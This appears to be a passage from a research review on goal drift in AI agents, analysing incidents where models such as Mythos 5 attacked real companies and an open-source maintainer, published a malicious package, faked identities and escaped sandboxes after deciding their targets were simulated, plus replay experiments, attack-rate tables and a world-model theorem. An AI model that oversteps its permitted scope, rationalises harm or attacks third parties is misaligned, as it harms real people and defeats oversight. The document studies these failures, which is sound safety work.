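*Inherited Goal Drift* reports related behaviour in newer models. In one test, researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, changing the goal from profit to emissions, but kept the agent's earlier messages. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting. In another test, most models invested new money according to their new goal but kept their old shares. They had identified the new goal correctly, so a false picture cannot explain this kind of drift.

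Momentum can also help an agent keep to its rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), after resisting a manager's pressure once, a DeepSeek model resisted the next attempt in 95% of cases, compared with 25% if its first turn had involved no pressure. The effect worked in the other direction for a Kimi model, which, after a neutral follow-up question, corrected 62% of its spontaneous violations but only 20% of those induced by an employee's appeal to costs.

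The content of an instruction also affects drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected either. Momentum alone would not explain this difference, because it would not favour one value over another. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure.

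*Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes such drift without assuming a hidden desire. It defines agentic pressure as a force that builds up as an agent interacts with its environment, and locates it in the context in which the agent decides, not in a psychological state. An agent under this pressure may still reason fluently and know the rules, but reinterpret or discount them to preserve its progress.

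### Explanations that need no motive

The simplest alternative to motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 extended a true belief to a situation where it was false. The exercise was a simulation, and the model had good reason to think so before it reached the internet. Suppose it initially considered a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent outputs would multiply the odds of "real" by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and make the two possibilities roughly equally likely. The run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so even a very strong initial belief should have weakened.

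Mythos 5 often took realistic details as further evidence of a simulation. A model could discount such details by assuming that the simulation was a perfect replica, since every output would then be equally likely in a simulation or a real environment. But even on that assumption, the details would not make a simulation more likely. The persistence of an early belief would also not explain why the model became less willing to admit possible harm.

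The model's written record may explain part of that decline. Compaction shortened it to a summary twice during the run. Admissions of possible harm fell to almost nothing after the first summary, but jumped to about 40% after the second and settled near 30%. In AISI's incident, the summary described real people as "personas", so the model resumed work from notes that already contained the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that compaction can also erase constraints. Like the stale records discussed earlier, such errors can occur without any motive on the model's part.

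Mixed signals explain the internal research model's behaviour better than Mythos 5's. The research model found real contradictions in its evidence and tested them, whereas Mythos 5 never systematically checked whether the internet was real.

A general lack of ability is unlikely, since Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence when it saw each piece separately. It might still have been unable to combine so many clues over a long run. *The Horizon Gap* gives some reason to doubt that a full context causes such failures. When agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, their breakdowns had no clear correlation with how full their context was. A failure to combine clues should also produce errors in both directions, but these models' errors mostly favoured continuing.

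A drive to finish the task is harder to separate from simple momentum, because both predict that a model will carry on. One way to separate them is to change what the model gains by stopping. Anthropic gave the internal research model a command that would end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command within four turns in every run restarted from the point where its target had disappeared. It used the command within ten turns in only 40% of runs restarted from a later point, where it was deliberating about whether the internet was real.

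The lack of an acceptable way to stop and how far the model had already gone therefore both seem to have mattered. But the experiment measured whether the model quit, not how it interpreted the evidence. A more direct test would keep the evidence the same and reward the model only for reaching a real system. If its goal were shaping its beliefs, it should then become too ready to conclude that systems were real.

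### The search for a cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, whether or not it is true. They had little information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so their evidence is indirect. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause.

Milder forms of biased reasoning did appear during reinforcement learning, in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. In the most common form, 42% of the flagged cases, the model acknowledged a constraint but argued that the tests would not check it. The rate did not rise during training, and for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late. If training had directly rewarded the habit, it would probably have become more common. However, Anthropic is unsure how closely these mild cases relate to the severe bias in the incident.

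The closest match came from a small set of tasks that involved using websites and computer applications. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 behaved recklessly or dishonestly and excused this on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Some of the tasks were faulty and could not be solved, and the model responded by inventing data or guessing large numbers of passwords. The websites were in fact simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would explain how they could start with a false belief without having a motive for it, but not why they think reckless behaviour is acceptable in a simulation.

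Reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning under some conditions. Howe and Carroll trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to favour certain choices, such as a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less, and a judge model rated its reasoning as increasingly motivated. This happened whether the training favoured cautious or risky choices. The main set-up encouraged rationalisation by asking the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles. Without that step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

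These findings are compatible with Anthropic's because Anthropic counted biased reasoning within training episodes, while Howe and Carroll tested trained models on instructions that opposed what they had learned. A model rewarded for persistence might rarely need to rationalise during training, and do so only when it later meets a limit that conflicts with persisting.

Flawed training tasks may also have made the models more reckless. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, the model became willing to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack other systems. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that such flaws contributed to the incidents, but it is evidence about willingness to do harm more than about biased beliefs.

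Anthropic is more confident about some training tasks it left out. It had built early versions of these tasks, which were impossible to complete properly, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

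Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment tasks. It scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained with more alignment tasks about 2.8. The bias was therefore already present at the checkpoint, and the rest of Mythos 5's training reduced it less than half as much as training with the additional tasks did.

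## Does correcting the picture correct the behaviour?

The four explanations of drift make different predictions about what happens when an agent attacking a company learns that the company is real. If the agent attacked because it thought the company was simulated, it should stop. If it has the wrong goal, it should carry on, because the truth doesn't conflict with that goal. If nobody specified the boundary, telling the agent what it is permitted to do should matter more than telling it what is real. If commitment to the task distorts the agent's beliefs, corrections should fail whenever they leave room for a more convenient interpretation.

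After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and AISI tested these predictions by changing what the models had seen and letting them continue.

### Editing a recorded run

Resampling starts from the record of a run that has already happened and works as follows:

1. Researchers cut the record just before an action they want to explain.
2. They edit something in it, such as the output of a command, and keep an unedited copy for comparison.
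3. The model continues from each version. In longer replays, another model writes the results of its commands, so that nothing reaches a real system.
4. They repeat this many times, and a grader model counts how often the action recurs.

If the action becomes rarer after the edit and nothing else has changed, the edit is the likely cause. A model's chain of thought can't establish the cause by itself, because models don't always write down what drives their choices. Anthropic still has more confidence in chains of thought and answers to questions than in resampling, whose results depend on details of the set-up. Among resampling results, it most trusts comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect all the conditions similarly.

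Researchers can change the evidence a model sees, such as a security certificate, but the model still has to interpret it. They can also change the model's belief directly by writing the opening words of its reasoning, called a prefill, so that it starts from a given conclusion. An agent that interprets evidence badly but acts sensibly on its beliefs would respond much more to a prefill than to a certificate.

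### Hints and certainty

Anthropic replayed the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, starting from two points before the harm. At action 58, the model was exploring the services it could reach. At action 67, it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers added either signs that the surroundings were real, such as genuine certificate details, or matching signs that the surroundings were fake. The researchers followed the model for five turns after that.

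At action 67, signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed near 45%. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, with no clear effect from the edits. This result is less informative because the action was looking around a public website, which does little harm even if the site is real.

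The 88% figure could mean either that Mythos 5's belief moved too little or that it gave harm too little weight, because "might be real" covers a wide range of probabilities. In the earlier example of an agent that can act or ask first, an agent that gives harm a weight of 100 acts as long as it puts the probability of "real" below 0.08. Evidence could raise its estimate from 0.01 to 0.05, and it might start to mention that the target could be real, yet it would still act. An agent with a weight of 10 would act until the probability reached 0.8, so the figure fits both agents.

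Another measurement suggests that the belief may not have changed much. Anthropic ended some replays by asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. Across both starting points, the model said they would or might in 10% of unedited replays, 17% of those with signs of reality and 3% of those with signs of fakery. The difference between 10% and 17% is within the margin of error. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model, but even after signs of reality, more than 80% of the answers showed no such awareness. The hints changed how Mythos 5 described its target more than what it said about the consequences.

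Stating the fact outright had a much larger effect. The researchers added one line to the previous output, stating that the address was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. An agent wholly indifferent to harm would have had no reason to switch.

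A few passages in the original run do look like indifference. Five times, Mythos 5 noticed signs that its environment was real but set the question aside because its next step would work either way. It was not considering a harmful action at any of these times, so it may only have been working out whether a command would succeed.

### Putting the conclusion into the model's reasoning

The internal research model broke into a real company's system and stopped after recognising the company's name, but Anthropic found that the model was unlikely to stop even once its false picture had been corrected. The researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition and counted how often the model backed off within ten actions.

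| Change to the record | Backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name or other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |

The bottom row shows the clearest case in any of these experiments of a belief controlling an action. When the model's reasoning began from the premise that the situation was real, the model always backed off. The neutral opening, which served as a control, produced a somewhat higher rate than no change. Interrupting the model's reasoning may therefore have had a small effect, but the content of the statement clearly accounts for most of the difference.

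The top row is less reassuring, because the model carried on in more than nine replays out of ten even though it could see a real company's name. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, so that a model that explained away one clue would also explain away the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

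Anthropic also replayed the earlier period when the model was trying to work out whether the internet was real. The original evidence was mixed, and the model usually concluded that it was in a simulation. When the researchers supplied only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model interpreted it correctly and never tried to attack the targets. But in every replay it continued the task by looking for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps looking and has no way to end the task will have repeated chances to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

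Its answers to a hypothetical question fit this pattern. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued with its task anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing its plan. The model could therefore accept a rule against attacking real systems and still attack one, because it kept deciding that the rule did not apply.

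### A belief about permission

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so further evidence of that should not have changed its behaviour. Anthropic checked this by inserting a domain registration record showing that the business was several years old. It also tried two clues about permission: a notice in the company's system that access was not permitted, and a more forceful note from the operator prohibiting access. The table shows how often the model then engaged with the company's system. "Intrusive actions" are scans, changes to data and attempts to get around the login.

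| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Intrusive actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice reduced the serious behaviour most. Intrusive actions fell by about 90%, while reading fell by a little more than half. Some of the remaining reading was of pages that anyone may visit.

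These results show that a model's picture of its environment can be accurate about what exists but wrong about what is allowed. Opus 4.7 had mostly assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise, and correcting that assumption largely corrected the behaviour. However, the operator's note was also an order, which a model may follow without any change in its beliefs. The notice is better evidence that a belief mattered, because it came from the target's system and not from someone with authority over the model.

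### Sixteen corrections and a prohibition

The behaviour was hardest to change in AISI's replays of Mythos 5's attack on the open-source maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the compaction summary from which the model resumed its work. An edit to the summary simulates a model that learned a fact earlier and wrote it down. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from every version of the summary, including the baseline.

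They then added up to 16 further corrections, some of which addressed Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. They replaced the claim that the maintainer was an AI agent with the fact that the maintainer used Claude Code, a programming assistant. They also stated that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack "lands on real people, with real-world consequences". Another correction was that no machine in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag.

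The researchers ran Mythos 5 with every even number of corrections from 0 to 16, 25 times each, for up to 50 turns per run. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer. With about four corrections, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one line was enough, but the differences between the experiments probably matter. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output, before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. AISI's corrections were scattered through a long summary, after the model had created a false account and posted a disguised attack on the project's page. An instruction had much less influence on Mythos 5 after the model had taken a few more turns, and the same may be true of facts.

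The summary also kept the old plan. Even with all the corrections, its next steps included submitting a code change with a hidden payload. A model resuming from these notes found a plan to attack someone alongside statements that the person was real and off limits. The model may therefore have persisted partly because it was following its own to-do list. Testing a summary with the corrections but without the plan would show how much the plan contributed.

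Finally, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, this result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight. Still, the prohibition stopped 22 runs, while 16 corrections had stopped none. The corrections had already stated that the maintainers were out of scope, so the model responded far more to being told what to do than to being told the facts.

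### Saying one thing and doing another

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch between answers and actions in five other models. All seven models they compared consistently said, when asked, that continuing the attack would harm a real person. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued anyway. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it was more aware that it might be undergoing a test.

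The definition of continuing an attack was broad and included preparing for one as well as carrying one out. Typically, even models that did not continue the attack left the original run's harm to the maintainer in place.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap, while the other three models that attacked showed a slight one at most. A question about harm may prompt a model to consider something it otherwise would not have, and to give the cautious answer. The question about reality is more neutral, so the three models that attacked after answering it correctly provide stronger evidence.

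This gap need not involve dishonesty. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered the question the researchers asked it separately. Its answer shows what it could conclude when asked, but that conclusion may have little influence on a long task if nothing in the task raises the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

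Timing may also explain part of the gap for Mythos 5. The researchers compared answers at the start of a replay with actions over the following turns. The 25 runs in which Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated had begun with all 16 corrections. The corrections changed its answers at first, but the effect did not last. Its stated belief may therefore have matched its behaviour again by the time it took some of its harmful actions.

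Another possible way to correct a model's picture is to ask it to investigate for itself. In a further experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues instructed models to find out whether the maintainer was real and report back. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models tested said in most runs that the maintainer was real. The investigation took place in a simulated environment, so it is unclear what a reasonable investigator should have concluded, but the other models faced the same difficulty and usually reached the right answer.

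### Limits of the replays

All these replays begin partway through a run that had already gone wrong. The model inherits its earlier choices and may continue the pattern, as experiments on drift over long runs suggest. The results therefore show how hard it is to correct an agent that is already misbehaving, which may be much harder than preventing the misbehaviour from the start. The replay from action 58 of the Mythos 5 run is a partial exception, because the model had not yet done anything harmful, but it was already using the internet connection it had found.

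Edits can also create evidence that would never occur naturally. No ordinary connection software displays a message that a server is "not a range replica", and a model would be unlikely to write a summary that contradicts its own plan so plainly. During a replay, another model makes up the results of later commands, so a model that notices it is in a simulation is correct. This makes it hard to interpret a replay in which the model says the target is simulated and then attacks.

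The experiments record what a model writes in its reasoning or answers when asked, but not the belief that guides its actions. Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question and the supposed reader. A prefill avoids part of this problem, because the researchers know exactly how the reasoning starts, but they cannot be sure that the model believes what they wrote. It might treat the statement that a target is real as a cue that it is expected to stop.

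### How the explanations fare

The false-picture explanation fits the research model best. Changing its starting premise raised the rate at which it backed off from 0% to 100%, which would be hard to explain if its beliefs about the target made no difference. Mythos 5's response to the one-line statement also supports this explanation, as do the simulated exercises that Anthropic built to reproduce its incidents. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while saying that both were real.

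That regularity does not show whether a model does harm because it believes nobody real will suffer, or adopts the belief because it is about to do harm. If the belief were an innocent mistake, strong evidence should correct it and the correction should last. But the research model went on attacking in most replays after it had seen the company's name, and Mythos 5 gradually returned to its old answer about the maintainer. Both models also looked for a new simulated target or route when the facts ruled out the old one. Commitment to the task explains this better than an innocent mistake does, because a committed agent would give up a convenient belief only when the evidence left no alternative, and would then look for another way to continue.

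The unspecified boundary remains the best explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour, since that behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission but not evidence about reality. The unspecified boundary explains much less of Mythos 5's behaviour. Stating the boundary as a fact in Mythos 5's notes had no visible effect, and even an outright prohibition sometimes failed.

The experiments also rule out the simplest form of the wrong-goal explanation, in which the agent cares only about the flag, because such an agent would have ignored the one-line statement and the prefill. They do not rule out an agent that gives harm some weight, but much less than its developers intended. That agent would continue when it had only hints that the target was real and stop when it was certain, as Mythos 5 did before it committed to its plan. To distinguish it from an agent that is too slow to believe the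 target is real, researchers could raise the stated probability that the target is real in small steps and record where the model stops. In the earlier example, an agent with the intended weight on harm would stop at 8%, while one with a tenth of that weight would continue until 80%.

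## Do more capable agents drift less?

If false beliefs about the environment cause drift, progress in AI might reduce drift without any work aimed at it. A more capable agent should be better at telling a live server from a replica, and the internal research model always backed off once its reasoning started by assuming the situation was real. There is also a mathematical argument that broadly competent agents must have accurate world models. But a world model that is accurate about most things can still be wrong about the fact that matters in a given situation, and an agent with the wrong goal can use an accurate model to pursue it.

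### What competence requires

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a world model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a world model, whether or not anyone built one in.

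The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

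The theorem covers any agent that meets the following condition for every goal up to depth n:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

Here δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ = 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The condition depends only on performance, not on the agent's architecture or training.

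Anyone who knows how such an agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for a transition with a true probability of 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
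| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

How precisely an agent must have learned its environment depends heavily on the depth of the goals. An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible on goals of depth 1,001 must have learned its environment about as precisely as one that achieves nine tenths on goals of depth 101. The error bound of 0.71 is no constraint, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 cannot be off by more than 0.5.

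The proof works by offering the agent a choice of two goals and observing which it pursues. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. The robot will push ten times, and its first possible goal is for the door to open at most r times, while its second is for the door to open more than r times. When r is 6, the door opens more than r times with probability 0.65, so a perfect robot pursues the second goal. When r is 7, that probability falls to 0.38 and the robot switches to the first goal. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes narrow the range, and similar choices for every state and action recover the whole model. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

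This result depends on the agent having long goals. An agent that must reach its goal with its next action needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Given two doors, it would choose the same one whether they opened 90% and 20% of the time or 50% and 40%. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a perfect agent of this kind gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

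They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's strict condition may therefore matter less in practice, at least in small environments.

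### Where an accurate model can still be wrong

The theorem allows large relative errors about rare events. Suppose a command reaches a live server once in a thousand times. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101, the theorem allows an error of up to about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Test networks presumably also connect to the real internet by accident only rarely, and an agent could be highly competent without having learned that this happens.

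The environment's probabilities also have to stay the same, but drift often begins when something changes. The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers such changes. It shows how to infer a causal model from an agent's ability to adapt. Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

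For example, suppose a notice saying "no internet access" always appears with a sealed network during training. An agent can plan for any goal in that environment if it knows that the two go together. If someone then leaves the connection open but keeps the notice, the agent also needs to know that the notice does not seal the network. An agent can be good at new tasks without knowing this.

The result from Richens and colleagues is also limited by its assumption that the agent can observe its environment fully. An agent looking at a website that may be a replica cannot see whether it is one, which is what it most needs to know. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be as flexible in such environments.

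Finally, the theorem shows that an agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent can have knowledge and not apply it. Mythos 5, for example, recognised most signs of the real internet when it saw them separately, but almost none during its attack.

A variant of the theorem applies to agents whose world model is wrong. If such an agent performs well by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. In principle, researchers could then identify a false belief from behaviour alone. But the demonstration used an environment with only 20 states, and Richens and colleagues leave methods for larger environments to future work.

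### Good directions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that an AI system can perform well with an incoherent picture of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model nearly always gave legal turns and found valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its directions, they found streets that could not have existed. When they forced the model to take detours, it often failed to reach its destination.

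Their 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports a similar result for planetary orbits. A model trained on simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The laws that best fitted these predictions made no physical sense and varied with the sample of solar systems.

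Neither result contradicts the theorem. The taxi model performed well on ordinary journeys, but the theorem requires good performance on a much wider range of goals. An agent that could travel between any two junctions, through long sequences of destinations, would have coped with a detour. The taxi model failed on detours, so it lacked the competence that, under the theorem, implies an accurate map.

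The orbit model differs because its predictions were accurate. The theorem covers how one state follows another, but not the law behind the change. A model given only positions also has no direct information about forces. It can therefore predict familiar orbits without being able to predict the effect of doubling a planet's mass. Similarly, an agent can learn that a notice and a sealed network occur together without being able to predict what would happen if one of them changed.

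### A better map and the wrong goal

Even a perfect model of its environment would not prevent drift if the agent had the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that better predictions would make such an agent more effective at pursuing that goal. In CoinRun, for example, an agent whose goal was to reach the right-hand end of the level rather than the coin would get there more reliably.

In the earlier example, an agent can act for a gain of 10 or ask first for a gain of 2. A more accurate model of its environment helps only if the agent gives harm enough weight. If that weight is below 8, the agent acts even when it is certain that the target is real.

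Greater skill can also lead an agent to cause harm even if its goal and beliefs stay the same. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q and has no effect if it fails. An agent that gives harm a weight of 100 and puts the probability of "real" at 0.05 values an attack at q × (10 − 5) = 5q. It asks first while q is below 0.4, but attacks once it is good enough at hacking to raise q above 0.4.

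A more capable agent may be more likely to notice that its target is real, but it also has more to gain from attacking if it doesn't notice or doesn't care. Theory cannot settle which of these opposing effects is larger.

### A hundred simulated challenges

AISI compared eight recent models in a test based on the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues automatically generated 100 scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a target described as in scope. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, as it would when resuming a long task. Another model, Opus 5, simulated the environment.

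The test tracked how far each model went towards attacking a third party through the software supply chain. A model could investigate the third party, develop an attack, create a fake identity, influence a human reviewer and finally try to deliver malicious code. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage, and the main reason it gave in its chain of thought when it stopped earlier.

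| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
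| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but they stopped for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if it faced smaller obstacles or had greater skills. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on a route after it failed to get an email account and a test to check that users are human blocked it from the code-sharing site GitHub. The reasons are only indicative, because models often gave several at once.

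The more capable models attacked more often, both from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. This may be partly because the less capable models lacked the skill to attack more often. However, the measured rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

The later Claude models do not follow this pattern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its hacking tests, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only one run out of 300. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every reported hacking test, and it never reached the final stage. A lack of skill cannot explain these low rates, but the models may have behaved better because they recognised that AISI was testing their alignment.

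GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents behave better when they understand their environment more accurately. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, while no other model did so in more than 24% of runs. Yet it had the second-highest attack rate. An agent that knows its target is fictional does no harm by attacking it, so this rate may overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack a real person. But the attacks were still outside the scope of its task.

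AISI's comparison does not include Mythos 5.2, a newer model (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Low attack rates from that model would also be hard to interpret, because awareness of being tested affects its choices more often than it affects those of its recent predecessors (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

### Less bias, but no steady decline in harm

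Anthropic measured biased reasoning in its models from Claude 4 onwards. It ran each model five times on each of the 12 scenarios it had used to compare Mythos 5 versions, and scored the results on the same scale. In one severe case, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

Most models up to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The decline was not steady, since Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and the later Mythos 5 about 4. Anthropic built the scenarios to elicit biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other existing models, so they may be less effective at revealing the newest models' biases.

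Greater capability is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview's successors in the Opus 4 line but still reasoned with considerable bias. Anthropic rated Opus 5 as only comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. The comparison of Mythos 5 versions suggests that changes in training are a better explanation. During Opus 5's training, the average score fell from about 4.4 to 1.7, even though Anthropic was not yet tracking biased reasoning.

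Models with less biased reasoning did not always cause less harm. The table shows two of Anthropic's other simulated tests, with the models in rough order of release. One test used the hacking challenges that had no solution inside the stated scope, on which Mythos 5 did very badly. The other gave the models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

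| Model | Severe harm in hacking challenges | Attempts to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models mostly tried to escape less often, except for Mythos 5, but severe harm in the hacking challenges did not show the same decline. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5, but somewhat more often than Opus 4.6, whose reasoning was much more biased. Opus 4.6 may have lacked the skill to do such harm rather than the willingness, though Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models.

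The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are also far above those in AISI's test. Anthropic used an auditor that tried to provoke harm. It also counted faking an identity or deceiving someone as severe harm, whereas AISI counted these as earlier stages. How much the newer models have improved therefore depends heavily on the test.

Anthropic's replays of the original incidents come closest to testing whether more capable models have a more accurate picture of their environment. Anthropic gave nine models the records of the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents, paused just before a harmful step, and asked whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 most often said they were, in about 65% and 79% of answers respectively. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 said so least often, less even than the older Opus 4.6, so greater capability did not guarantee a more accurate picture.

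The newer models also did not always behave better. At the point where the research model began to attack neighbouring machines, Opus 4.6 held back on the next turn in about 85% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 75%, and Opus 5 in almost none. Later in the same record, where the research model had recognised a real company's name, Mythos 5.1 backed off more often than any other model, but only in about 14% of replays. As in the other replays, starting from an attack already under way may have made the models more likely to continue it.

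## Can drift be predicted from behaviour in training?

Developers need to predict what an agent will do in new situations, because greater capability does not guarantee that it will behave well there. Its behaviour in training can be misleading when two goals make the same behaviour optimal, as in CoinRun. Bellot and colleagues prove that training behaviour can be insufficient to predict later behaviour even when the observer knows the goal and the agent pursues it flawlessly. This is because the agent's choice in a new environment depends on what it believes would happen there, and very different beliefs can fit the same training behaviour.

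### What an observer can rule out

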